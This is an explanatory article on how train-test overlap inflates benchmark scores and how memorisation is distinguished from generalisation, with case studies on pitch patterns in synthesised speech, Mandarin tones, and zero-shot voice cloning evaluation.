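# Memorisation and generalisation in generative models when test material overlaps with the training data

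## What memorisation, generalisation and train-test overlap mean

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, speech, images or other data after training on a large collection of examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the weights as holding statistical relationships learned from the training data, so they do not work like an archive. Where those relationships are strong enough, the program can reproduce a particular example word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Generalisation means that the program performs just as well on material that was not in its training data.

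The difference matters most when someone tests the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions with an answer key or recordings with correct transcripts, and a scoring rule. As a safeguard, developers traditionally fit the model to a training set, then score it on a held-out test set that shares nothing with the training set. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that a model that captured its training data perfectly but failed on everything else would be little use. Only testing on held-out items can reveal that failure. They call letting test sentences into the training set "data contamination".

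### Perplexity and word error rate

Many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. Two other measures are common for language and speech, and for both, lower is better.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text. For a text of N words, perplexity is the Nth root of the inverse of that probability, or P(text)^(−1/N) (Singh, 2024, *Natural Language Processing*). For example, if a model gives the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the same text had been in the training data,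 each probability might have risen to 1/2, which would have lowered the perplexity to 2 without the model predicting any other text better.

Word error rate measures the mistakes made by speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. A tutorial at the artificial-intelligence conference IJCAI (2015) defines it as the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a human-made reference transcript. If the reference is "the train to York leaves at ten past nine tonight" and the recogniser returns "the train to cork leaves at ten nine tonight then", it has replaced one word, dropped one and added one. Three errors over ten reference words give a rate of 30%. The rate also depends on who is talking (the tutorial notes lower rates for native speakers and for men), so two sets of recordings can differ in difficulty regardless of any overlap with the training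 data.

### How test material gets into the training data

Train-test overlap is any sharing of material between a model's training data and the tests used to evaluate it. Before developers trained on text from across the web, whoever designed a test generally fixed the training set too. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this changed. Developers now choose the training data and often keep them secret, while other people write the tests and often publish them, so nobody controls both. Overlap then arises in several ways. Test sets are posted on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers collect them. Many tests also use material that was already public. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, takes its passages from Wikipedia. Finally, anyone who runs a test through a company's online model sends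 the company the test items, which it may store and later train on.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much test material appears in training corpora. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the item as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, 17 terabytes of filtered web text for training language models, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU (exam-style questions in many subjects) were dirty. So were 40.1% of those from SQuAD, a reading test for which they searched for the passage and not the question. Some benchmarks had no dirty items. A benchmark's age helps explain the difference. AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, was absent from the older corpora, but three of its problems appeared in a web crawl from January 2025.

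Such finds are more likely in a larger web corpus simply because it contains more quizzes, blog posts and papers that quote test items. An exact search also undercounts the copies, since it misses reworded ones.

### What can overlap

Training and test data can share more than whole test items, though these are the most obvious overlap. For speech in particular, a test can repeat the training data in one respect and be new in another.

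| What the training data share with the test | What a good score may then rest on |
| --- | --- |
| The whole item, with its answer | Recall of the answer |
| The question without the answer | Familiar wording, perhaps a solution from elsewhere |
| A near-duplicate, differing only in small details | Recall of the answer, in a form that an exact search misses |
| The same content in other words | A solution that carries over unchanged |
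| The transcript of a recording, without the audio | Knowing which words to expect |
| A single word, inside a new sentence | A stored pronunciation of that word |
| The speaker, saying something else | Familiarity with that voice |
| The source document, in other passages | Names, topic and style of that document |
| The annotation convention, meaning the habits of whoever wrote the reference answers | Matching those habits, mistakes included |

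The term "unseen" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear what the training data lacked. For example, a synthesiser (a model that turns text into speech) may be tested on a new sentence whose words were all in its training data, and a recogniser may be tested on a new recording of a sentence whose text was in its training data.

Only 10.9% of the dirty items that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline had the question without the correct answer, while 82.6% had both in the benchmark's own format. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that near-duplicates should count as seen, because a trivial formatting change does not remove the content from the training data.

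Reworded test items are harder to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that reword a test item's task or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. They also ran the filters that developers normally use to clean training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. A language model identified the duplicates, and checks by hand suggested that it missed more true duplicates than it flagged false ones, so the counts are probably low.

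### Memorisation as a counterfactual

A model has memorised a test item if a model trained in the same way, but without that item, would have done worse on it. If the second model would have done as well, the first has generalised. Finding the item in the training data, or seeing the model write it out, is therefore not enough to show memorisation.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a quantity. For a training item x,

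> memorisation of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

They estimated it by training 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of roughly 300. They measured each model by the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) it predicted correctly. The estimate for a news item set entirely in capitals was 0.65. Estimates were below 0.04 for a website's notices about new stock options, which followed a template with only the company and the figures changed, because a model could learn to predict one notice from the others. Estimates were also low for the very hardest texts, because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

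Word-for-word output is a much weaker sign of memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example prompt "The murder was committed by". A model may well continue with "John Doe", and the full sentence may well be in its training data, but the name is such a common placeholder that the model would not need to have seen that sentence to produce it. The paper's test compares a continuation's probability after its own opening with its probability after other openings drawn at random from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria labelled as memorised failed this test. The test approximates the counterfactual measure and takes less computation. The two correlated at 0.71 on 50 sequences, so the percentages are rough, but it is hard to dispute that the earlier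 criteria label too many sequences as memorised.

Cooper and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which a prompt supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Models succeed equally often on text from inside and outside the training data. Their more realistic experiment used Wikipedia and OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. Given the opening of a passage from its training data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases. It did so about a quarter as often on comparable passages that were not in the training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

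Lemley and Cooper distinguish memorisation, a property of the weights, from extraction, which is getting the text out with a prompt. In a multiple-choice test, a leaked item only has to make the right option a little more probable to raise the score, even if no prompt would get the model to recite the question.

Repetition and simplicity both make a text easier for a model to reproduce. Each further copy pushes the weights in the same direction, and a text with a regular pattern leaves less to store. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, measured simplicity by how much a standard compression program could shrink a text, and found that more compressible texts needed fewer repeats. They also found complicated texts that a model retained after they appeared once in training. Corpus size also matters. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues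 (2025) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the researchers had planted certain texts, including test items, in the training data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on items from three of the benchmarks. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had a weaker effect.

Repetition also complicates the definition. If a corpus holds a hundred copies of a question, removing one changes almost nothing, so by the formula above that copy is hardly memorised at all. To judge a benchmark score, researchers have to take "without the item" to mean without any of its copies or near-duplicates. They also have to decide, and state, whether it means without every reworded version, because the measured memorisation depends on that choice.

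### Inflation and the difficulty of the seen items

The same counterfactual, applied to a score, gives inflation:

> inflation = (score on given test items) − (score the same model would get on them had those items been left out of training)

For perplexity and word error rate the sign flips, because memorisation pushes those numbers down.

Researchers usually can't train the second model. They can instead split the test into seen and unseen items and compare the scores, but the two groups may not be equally hard, which would distort the comparison. As a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 600 are in the training data.

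| | 600 seen items | 400 unseen items | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model as trained | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| Same model trained without the 600 | 78% | 70% | 74.8% |
| Inflation | 12 points | 0 points | 7.2 points |

Seen items beat unseen ones by 20 points. Only 12 of those are inflation. The other 8 were there in the clean model too, because the seen items happen to be easier. In general, write S and U for the actual model's scores on seen and unseen items, and s and u for the clean model's. Then

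> S − U = (S − s) + (s − u) + (u − U)

The left side is the observable gap. The right side contains inflation, the difference in difficulty, and a term for any effect that training on the seen items has on the unseen ones. In the example, that last term is zero, so the gap is inflation plus the difference in difficulty.

A difference in difficulty can also hide inflation. If the 600 seen items had been the harder ones, with a clean score of 60%, the same 12 points of inflation would have raised their score to 72%. The observed gap would be 2 points, and the benchmark would look almost unaffected by the overlap.

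Throwing out the seen items does not solve the problem. In the original example it leaves a score of 70%, which is 4.8 points below what the clean model gets on the full test. *Estimated performance gain*, a measure that *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean part, would come to 82 − 70 = 12 points, against a true overall inflation of 7.2. (That this matches the 12 points on the seen items is an accident of the numbers.)

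In real tests, seen and unseen items are likely to differ in difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that easy items tend to be short and formulaic, which makes them more likely to recur online, and Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. To correct for this, *Excess Separability* rates each item by how many reference models get it right, then compares seen and unseen items of equal rating. The reference models are either older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data.

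A model can also score higher on original test items than on reworded ones without having seen the originals in training. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and reworded items from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short passage. Clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, as large a gap as deliberately contaminated models showed, because rewording the tricky wrong endings had made the items harder for every model. Xiao and Cheng then subtracted a clean model's gap from the gaps of the other models. Averaged over their benchmarks, the remaining gap was 19 points for models trained on leaked test items and −1 for models trained only on the legitimate training items.

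A fuller correction replaces the outcome on each seen item with an estimate of the clean model's outcome, and keeps the observed outcome on the rest. In the invented example, 600 items at 78% and 400 at 70% average to the correct score of 74.8%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested this on the paired Hubble models, where the clean score is known. When the leaked items were hard, dropping them failed and estimating the clean outcomes worked better. The method requires the developer to plant a few test items in the training data at known rates, to learn what memorisation looks like in that model.

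The last term of the equation, (u − U), is not always zero either. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on half the items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half, so comparing seen with unseen items would have shown no gap. Wei, Li and colleagues count such gains on unseen items as part of generalisation, which fits the definition above. Olmo 3's accuracy on a related test of detective stories did not change, but it was close to chance on that test before the extra training, so the result is weak evidence of how far the gain extended. In the Hubble models, where the planted items were scattered through ordinary web text, scores on unseen items mostly did not change.

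## Pitch patterns that synthesised speech shows only on words seen in training

Comparing a model's results on seen and unseen test items does not usually show how well a model that had learned the rule would have done on the unseen ones. For some features of speech, this is known in advance. These features follow from the way the throat works, so people produce them on every word, including newly invented ones. If a speech synthesiser produces such a feature only on words from its training recordings, it may have stored the feature word by word. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in two synthesisers in *Assessing the Ability of Neural TTS Systems to Model Consonant-Induced F0 Perturbation*.

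### How a consonant changes the pitch of the next vowel

The pitch of a voice depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. This rate is called the fundamental frequency, or f0, and is measured in hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second. Speakers stop the vibration for voiceless consonants such as "p", "t", "f" and "s", and can let it continue for their voiced counterparts "b", "d", "v" and "z". The vibration continues almost undisturbed during sonorants such as "m", "n" and "l", so phoneticians use these sounds as a baseline. In consonant-induced pitch perturbation, a vowel starts at a higher pitch after a voiceless consonant than after a sonorant or, in most measurements, a voiced consonant.

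The usual explanation is that speakers stiffen their vocal folds to stop them vibrating during a "p", and the folds are still stiff when the vowel begins, so they vibrate faster. Kirby and Ladd (2016), in *Effects of obstruent voicing on vowel F0*, cite recordings of the muscle that stretches the folds, in which activity peaked midway through voiceless stops in both Dutch and American English. Their own measurements of French and Italian showed raised pitch after "p" and "f", while vowels after "b" and "v" followed the same pitch course as vowels after "m". Ting, Clayards and colleagues (2025), in *The Crosslinguistic Distribution of Vowel and Consonant Intrinsic F0 Effects*, found a difference in the same direction in all twenty languages they examined. Its size varied greatly, so physiology may not fully explain it.

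People also show the effect on words they have never heard. Kirby and Ladd note that House and Fairbanks measured it on nonsense sequences in 1953, and that Hanson's 2009 study of American English, which introduced the "m" baseline, also used non-words.

The measured size of the effect depends on the point in the vowel and the method used. Xu and Xu (2021), in *Consonantal F0 perturbation in American English involves multiple mechanisms*, recorded eight Americans saying words such as "say", "they" and "nay" in a fixed sentence. In statements, vowels started on average 32 Hz above the baseline after voiceless consonants and 9 Hz above it after voiced ones. About 40 milliseconds later, the averages were 10 Hz and 0 Hz. For stops alone ("t" against "d", for instance), the starting pitch differed reliably only after the researchers smoothed the pitch curves, a common practice that blends the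 first few vibrations into those that follow. Language Log's *Consonant effects on F0 of following vowels* used a cruder measurement on a larger English dataset and found that pitch fell on average by about 10% after "p", "t" and "k", about 3% after "b", "d" and "g", and less after "m" and "n".

### Frequent and rare words in two synthesisers

Yang and colleagues tested Tacotron 2 (2018) and FastSpeech 2 (2020). Tacotron 2 generates speech one short frame at a time, with each frame depending on the earlier ones. FastSpeech 2 generates all the frames in parallel and has a separate component that predicts pitch. Both have public versions trained on LJ Speech, a set of recordings of a single speaker. The researchers could therefore compare each synthetic voice with the human voice it imitates and check which words appeared in the training data.

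The researchers drew 4,210 sentences at random from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words, and synthesised them with both models. For human speech, they used the LJ Speech recordings. An alignment program matched the audio to the text to find where each vowel began and ended, and they measured pitch at 21 evenly spaced points in each vowel. They dropped vowels shorter than 50 milliseconds and vowels in which the pitch measurement failed for more than half the duration.

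Next they split their list of 14,387 words in half by how common each word is in English. For each of the three voices, they took 1,000 vowels after voiceless consonants, 1,000 after voiced ones and 1,000 after sonorants from each half, giving 18 groups and 18,000 vowels in total. They then used a statistical model to estimate the average pitch curve for each type of consonant, allowing for differences between individual words and between vowels, since vowels such as "ee" are naturally higher in pitch than vowels such as "ah".

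The researchers used word frequency as a proxy for exposure, reasoning that a common word is more likely to have been in the training data. Such a proxy is useful mainly when the training data are secret. Here they could check it against the LJ Speech transcripts, which contained 70.69% of the frequent words and 31.74% of the rare ones. Frequency therefore tracks exposure only roughly, misclassifying nearly a third of the words in each half.

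On frequent words, both synthesisers matched the human speaker, with pitch at about 240–270 Hz after voiceless consonants and 190–220 Hz after voiced consonants and sonorants. On rare words, only the human recordings kept this pattern. FastSpeech 2 produced no systematic difference in the height or shape of the pitch curve between the three consonant types. Tacotron 2 still raised the pitch after voiceless consonants, but its curves after voiced consonants and sonorants had the wrong shape or range.

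Yang and colleagues then stopped using the proxy and sorted the synthesised words by whether they occurred in the LJ Speech transcripts. The pitch curves separated clearly by consonant type on seen words, but on unseen words the differences stayed close to zero throughout the vowel for both models.

| Voice | Frequent words | Rare words | Words absent from LJ Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speaker | Higher after voiceless consonants | Same pattern | No recordings to compare |
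| Tacotron 2 | Same as the human speaker | Higher after voiceless consonants, but wrong after the others | Little or no difference |
| FastSpeech 2 | Same as the human speaker | No systematic difference | Little or no difference |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models store the pitch pattern with particular words and have not learned a general link between consonant and pitch that they can apply to new words.

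### Deepfakes of public figures

The second experiment used In-the-Wild, a public collection of real and faked recordings of 58 public figures. Because the speakers' voices differ in pitch, Yang and colleagues rescaled each speaker's pitch values by that speaker's average and spread before combining them. On frequent words, both real and fake speech had the expected higher pitch after voiceless consonants than after voiced ones. On rare words, this difference remained in real speech but was much weaker in fake speech.

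The difference between frequent and rare words was smaller than with LJ Speech. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of speakers, who differ in dialect and style and speak in both formal and informal settings. They also suggest that the makers of these deepfakes used synthesisers trained on much larger corpora. Those corpora would have contained more of the test words, so the models could have reproduced more of the pattern from memory.

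This second suggestion is a conjecture. Nobody knows which corpora were used to train the models that produced the recordings, so the words cannot be sorted into seen and unseen. A larger corpus could weaken the contrast either because the models memorised more words or because they learned the rule, which Yang and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper might be possible with more varied data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does make it less likely that the loss on rare words is specific to Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2.

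### Whether memorisation explains the loss

The evidence that the two models lose the pattern on unseen words is fairly strong. The statistical treatment of individual words differed somewhat between the frequent and rare halves, but the pattern remained in human recordings analysed the same way. It is much less certain that the models lose the pattern because they never stored those words.

The obvious difficulty is that words missing from a modest set of recordings tend to be longer and rarer, with less predictable spelling and stress. A synthesiser can mispronounce them, and the alignment program, which works from the written text and a pronouncing dictionary, may then label a sound as "p" where the audio contains something else. Mislabelled sounds would shrink the measured difference even if the model applied the rule perfectly to the sounds it actually produced. Mispronunciation also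 depends on the form of the input. Tånnander, Gustafson and Edlund (2025), in *The impact of stress and boundary information in the input to neural TTS*, write that plain spelling works well for general text in some languages, but that phonetic symbols are often more robust for complex or irregular material.

Yang and colleagues propose that the models produce the overall pitch contour of an unfamiliar word at the expense of the small consonant effect, because it is unclear which syllable to stress and stress changes pitch across the whole word. But if stress varies from one unseen word to the next, the consonant effect might also be present and disappear in the average. In that case, uncertainty about stress would produce the same flat result as a failure to learn the rule. Yang and colleagues accept that weak traces may survive in rare words without showing up at the group level.

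The human comparison is also incomplete, because the human and synthetic voices read different sentences containing different words. The human speaker's "rare" words all come from LJ Speech, while most of the synthesisers' rare words do not. There are no human recordings of words absent from LJ Speech, so the table has an empty cell. Given the results with nonsense words, a person would almost certainly show the effect on these words too, but its size in those sentences is unknown.

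Exposure during training also does not fully explain FastSpeech 2's results. About 32% of the rare words were in the training recordings. If the model produced the full gap of roughly 50 Hz on those words and none on the rest, the average gap for rare words would be about 16 Hz, but Yang and colleagues found no systematic gap. The 32% counts distinct words and the average counts vowels, but most rare words contributed only one or two vowels, so the shares should be similar. Perhaps a word has to occur many times in training before the model stores its pitch, or perhaps rare words are harder whether or not they were in the training recordings. Tacotron 2's results were partly right on rare words and flat on unseen ones, which is closer to what exposure alone would predict.

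The two models are old and small by current standards, and each learned from one voice. Fullwood and Monrose (2026) tested 23 configurations of contemporary speech generators and found that all of them reproduced pitch accurately but had trouble with the sound quality of nasals such as "m" and of consonants such as "t". This is weak evidence about memorisation, because good overall pitch could hide a small error confined to rare words. Still, current systems may not fail as FastSpeech 2 did.

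Ordinary quality ratings might not reveal the failure. In a pilot described by Chenzi Xu in *The perception of f0 perturbations*, 40 English listeners recovered the starting pitch only weakly, and they varied enormously. However, *Modelling microprosodic effects can lead to an audible improvement in articulatory synthesis* (Krug, Gerazov and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding small pitch effects of this kind can audibly improve synthetic speech. A synthesiser could therefore get good ratings for naturalness, mostly on common words, even if the pattern is missing from its rare ones.

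### Mandarin tones on nonsense words

An earlier experiment with Tacotron 2 gave a more favourable result. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch contour, called its tone, is part of the word. The first tone is high and level, the second rises, the third dips and the fourth falls. In *Probing the phonetic and phonological knowledge of tones in Mandarin TTS models*, Zhu (2019) trained Tacotron 2 on 9,800 sentences read by one woman, then tested it for two kinds of pitch change on new sentences.

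The first test concerned tonal coarticulation, the slight shift in a tone's pitch caused by its neighbours. Zhu combined the syllables "ma", "mo" and "mi" in different tones into two-syllable words, most of them nonsense, and placed them in 576 sentences. The synthesised speech closely followed published measurements of native speakers. A tone that ended low lowered the pitch of the one after it, and a tone that started low slightly raised the peak of the one before it.

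So Tacotron 2 can apply a fine pitch effect to words absent from its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it stores all such detail word by word. The test was easier than the English one in some respects, because the new words consisted of simple syllables and the written input specified each syllable's tone, leaving no doubt about pronunciation or stress. This supports the suspicion that difficulty explains some of Yang and colleagues' findings.

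Zhu's other test used Tone-3 sandhi, a rule by which a third-tone syllable changes to a second tone before another third-tone syllable. With three in a row, which ones change depends on how the words are grouped. In "mi lao-shu" (Mickey Mouse) only the middle syllable changes, because "lao-shu" (mouse) forms a unit, while in "meng-gu yu" (Mongolian) the first two change. Zhu synthesised 38 two-syllable words, 32 three-syllable words and 39 longer phrases, all made entirely of third-tone syllables, and five linguists who were native speakers listened for errors.

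The model made few mistakes on two-syllable words and many on three-syllable ones. In the longer phrases it averaged 1.31 mistakes, compared with 0.92 for a version that also received information from BERT, a language model trained on text. Most mistakes in long sentences came from changing a tone at the wrong boundary, and few from failing to change one. Both versions varied their treatment of three-syllable words according to the words' structure. These results look like a partly learned rule combined with poor grammatical analysis. The near-perfect results on two-syllable words are weaker evidence for a rule, because most of those words were ordinary vocabulary that the model might have met in training.

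*The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin* (2025) found that in two-syllable words, the particular word and its meaning affected the pitch contour considerably more than the tone pattern did. The same paper argues that Taiwan Mandarin needs no sandhi rule for such words, because speakers could store them with the second tone. Word-specific pitch is therefore normal in human speech too, which complicates the contrast between people who follow rules and models that remember words. A synthesiser would differ from people if it failed to produce, on new words, a pattern that people produce even on nonsense words.

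### Stop consonants in widely recorded passages

A stop is a consonant such as "p" or "d" that briefly blocks the airflow. Voice onset time, the delay between the release of the stop and the start of vocal-fold vibration, is one cue to whether the stop is voiced. In *Language-specific phonetic realisation of stop voicing contrasts in English and Japanese synthesised speech*, Tanner, Shinohara and Chiu (2025) measured this and other cues in speech from XTTS, a more recent synthesiser that imitates a voice from a short sample. They copied the voices of eight English and 13 Japanese speakers, synthesised each voice in both languages and analysed 16,632 stops.

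The stops broadly followed the pattern of each language, but the voiceless ones had voice onset times that were too short. These were 17–36 milliseconds in English, compared with 40–60 in earlier studies of people, and 10–18 milliseconds in Japanese, compared with 25–60. English voiced stops, at 10–19 milliseconds, were within the human range. When the model produced English in a Japanese speaker's voice, the stops mostly resembled English ones, so it had separated a language's pronunciation from the speaker's identity at least to some degree.

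The choice of text makes it hard to say more about generalisation. The English sentences came from TIMIT, a standard speech corpus from 1993, and from four passages that phoneticians often record: *The Rainbow Passage*, *Please Call Stella*, *Comma Gets a Cure* and *Arthur the Rat*. Tanner and colleagues report no check for whether these texts, or recordings of them, were in XTTS's training data, and they did not need one for their aim of describing the synthesised sounds. If the passages were in the training data, the model's exposure to them could help explain the partly human-like stops. Overlap would not easily explain the stops that were too short, however, because memorising human recordings should have brought them closer to human values.

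### Tests that would separate memory from difficulty

Invented words are the simplest improvement, since a properly checked invented word cannot have been in any training corpus, even an undisclosed one. Yang and colleagues mention "blicket" and "splone", which people pronounce easily, but they did not synthesise any invented words. One-syllable words would be best because they leave no choice about which syllable to stress. Placing words such as "pab", "bab" and "mab" in turn in the same sentence would isolate the effect of the first consonant.

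Such a test is practical. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025), which studies whether models link certain sounds to certain meanings, generated invented words from 15 consonants and four vowels. After removing any that appeared in pronunciation dictionaries for several languages, it had 3,108. It then discarded those that Google's synthesiser mispronounced, which left 2,930, or 94%. A pitch test would need the same filter, because a mispronunciation could otherwise be mistaken for a failure to learn the pitch rule.

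A test of text models shows what evidence of generalisation could look like. English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) went further than inventing spellings. Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, and the researchers made up new lists that did not closely resemble any existing entry. When 500 of these lists were used in a translation task, the models almost always chose "a" for lists placed near the consonant-initial words and mostly "an" for those near the vowel-initial ones, so the pattern extended to items with no stored entry. This does not establish whether a synthesiser's pitch would generalise too, because a synthesiser has to produce a continuous sound rather than pick one of two words.

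Matched comparisons are better for measuring how much a model gains from having seen a real word, because invented words cannot show this. Each seen word would need an unseen partner of the same length, stress pattern, opening sound and frequency in English, in the same position in the same sentence. A person should also record the sentences. *PhonemeDF* (2026) supplies part of this design. It pairs real speech from LibriSpeech, a public corpus of read English, with synthetic versions from four text-to-speech models and three voice-conversion models, and marks the boundaries of each speech sound in both. Researchers would still have to establish which words each model had seen.

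The most direct test is to retrain the model without chosen words. The experimenter randomly splits a few hundred words from LJ Speech into two groups, then trains one copy of the synthesiser without any sentence that contains a word from the first group, and another without any sentence that contains a word from the second. Each word then appears in only one copy's training data, so length, spelling and stress cannot explain a difference between the copies. This is the counterfactual measure of memorisation, with the pitch gap between vowels after voiceless consonants and vowels after sonorants as the score.

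Each word therefore needs a partner with the other kind of consonant, and the two must always be in the same group. A near-zero difference between the copies would suggest a learned rule only if both still produced the pitch gap. The researchers would need several copies per group to average out chance differences between training runs. They would also have to decide whether to leave out "paddles" and "paddling" along with "paddle", the same choice about near-duplicates that arises with text.

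Training a synthesiser of this size takes little compute. Zhu trained the Mandarin Tacotron 2 in under two days on a single graphics card, starting from the weights of an English model. An English experiment would have to start from scratch, or from a model of another language, because an existing English model would already have been trained on the words. The models are old and small, which weakens conclusions about current systems but would make this experiment easier to run.

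Retraining could also test the remedies that Yang and colleagues propose, which are more varied data or an explicit link between consonants and pitch. Some evidence suggests that the second could work. Instead of the usual input, Naslund, Tannander and colleagues (2024) trained a synthesiser on phonological features, which describe how a speaker makes each sound. By recombining these features, they produced strongly nasal speech that was not in the training data. Acoustic measurements confirmed the nasality, but listeners found the speech lacking in authenticity, particularly in aspects of its prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

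## Voice cloning tested on new speakers and new text

Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2, the synthesisers in the pitch experiments, were each trained on a single voice. Many newer synthesisers can imitate almost any voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Developers call this zero-shot voice cloning, which implies that the speaker was not in the training data.

### How a synthesiser copies a voice from a short clip

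*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a system from Microsoft researchers that treats speech much as a language model treats text. An audio compression program turns each second of sound into 75 steps of eight numbers each. The first number in each step matters most for reconstructing the sound, and the others add detail. One network predicts the first number of each step from the earlier steps and the text, which it receives as a string of speech sounds. A second network then fills in the other seven.

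In training, the model learns to continue recordings, which normally have the same voice throughout. To clone a voice, the user supplies a three-second clip, its transcript and some new text. The model treats the clip as the start of a recording and continues it with the new text, using the same weights for every speaker.

*Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026) uses "zero-shot" to mean that the developers neither trained nor adapted the model on the target speaker. The method rules out adaptation, but confirming that the model wasn't trained on that speaker requires checking the training data.

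### What the usual scores would miss

Developers usually report two automatic scores, one of which measures speaker similarity. A speaker-verification network converts the clip and the synthetic speech into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers. These values hold only for that network. The network used in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) gave about 0.63 even when the synthesiser had copied someone else's voice.

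The other score is the word error rate of a recogniser that transcribes the synthetic speech. The official procedure for the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval, a common cloning test, uses the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and a verification network based on WavLM-large, according to *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026).

Neither speaker similarity nor word error rate distinguishes recall from generalisation. If the speaker was in the training data, the clip of their voice might prompt the model to recall it, and similarity would be high whether the model recalled the voice or generalised from the clip. When Wang and colleagues withheld the clip from VALL-E's first network, similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236 and the word error rate stayed at 5.9%. The output voice therefore depends on the clip, but this would also be true if the model needed the clip to recall a stored voice.

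Word error rate would also fail to show that a model had memorised a pronunciation from its training data, and it is unaffected by anything that leaves the words recognisable, including most errors of pitch. Arata and Kurihara (2026) add in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* that a speech recogniser may transcribe a mispronounced word as a plausible correct one, which hides the mistake.

The best systems also have little room left to improve on either score. *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesiser for more than 600 languages that reached a word error rate of 1.60% and a similarity of 0.741 on the English Seed-TTS test. Real recordings of the same speakers scored 2.14% and 0.734. At that level, a small advantage from memorisation would be hard to detect.

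### Keeping test speakers out of the training data

VALL-E was trained on Libri-Light, about 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by some 7,000 people, and tested mainly on the 40 speakers in LibriSpeech test-clean. Both collections consist of audiobooks recorded by volunteers, so without precautions they would probably share readers. *Libri-Light* (2019) reports removing every speaker who appears in LibriSpeech's development and test sets, along with files whose speaker was unknown. Wang and colleagues relied on this separation, which is about as good as can be expected.

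Removing a speaker from the training data may not remove the text they read, because another volunteer may have recorded the same book. *Libriheavy* (2023), a transcribed version of Libri-Light, keeps both the speakers and the books of its own test sets out of its training set. However, a synthesiser's training can also include text without audio. OmniVoice started from the weights of a text language model, which may have been trained on the same public-domain books.

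Arata and Kurihara trained T5Gemma-TTS partly on Libriheavy. They warn that Libriheavy contains all of LibriSpeech test-clean, so they call their English result an upper bound. The warning is probably mistaken, since *Libri-Light* and *Libriheavy* both report that the LibriSpeech test audio is absent.

Arata and Kurihara's choice of clip is a bigger problem. Their clip is a recording of the same sentence that the model has to speak, so the input already contains the right voice, pace and delivery. They acknowledge that this also gives an upper bound, but they describe it as the standard procedure and attribute it to VALL-E. But Wang and colleagues' main test of VALL-E used a clip of the same speaker saying a different sentence. In a variant where VALL-E continued the first three seconds of the real recording, its word error rate was 3.8% instead of 5.9%, partly because those three seconds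 were real speech.

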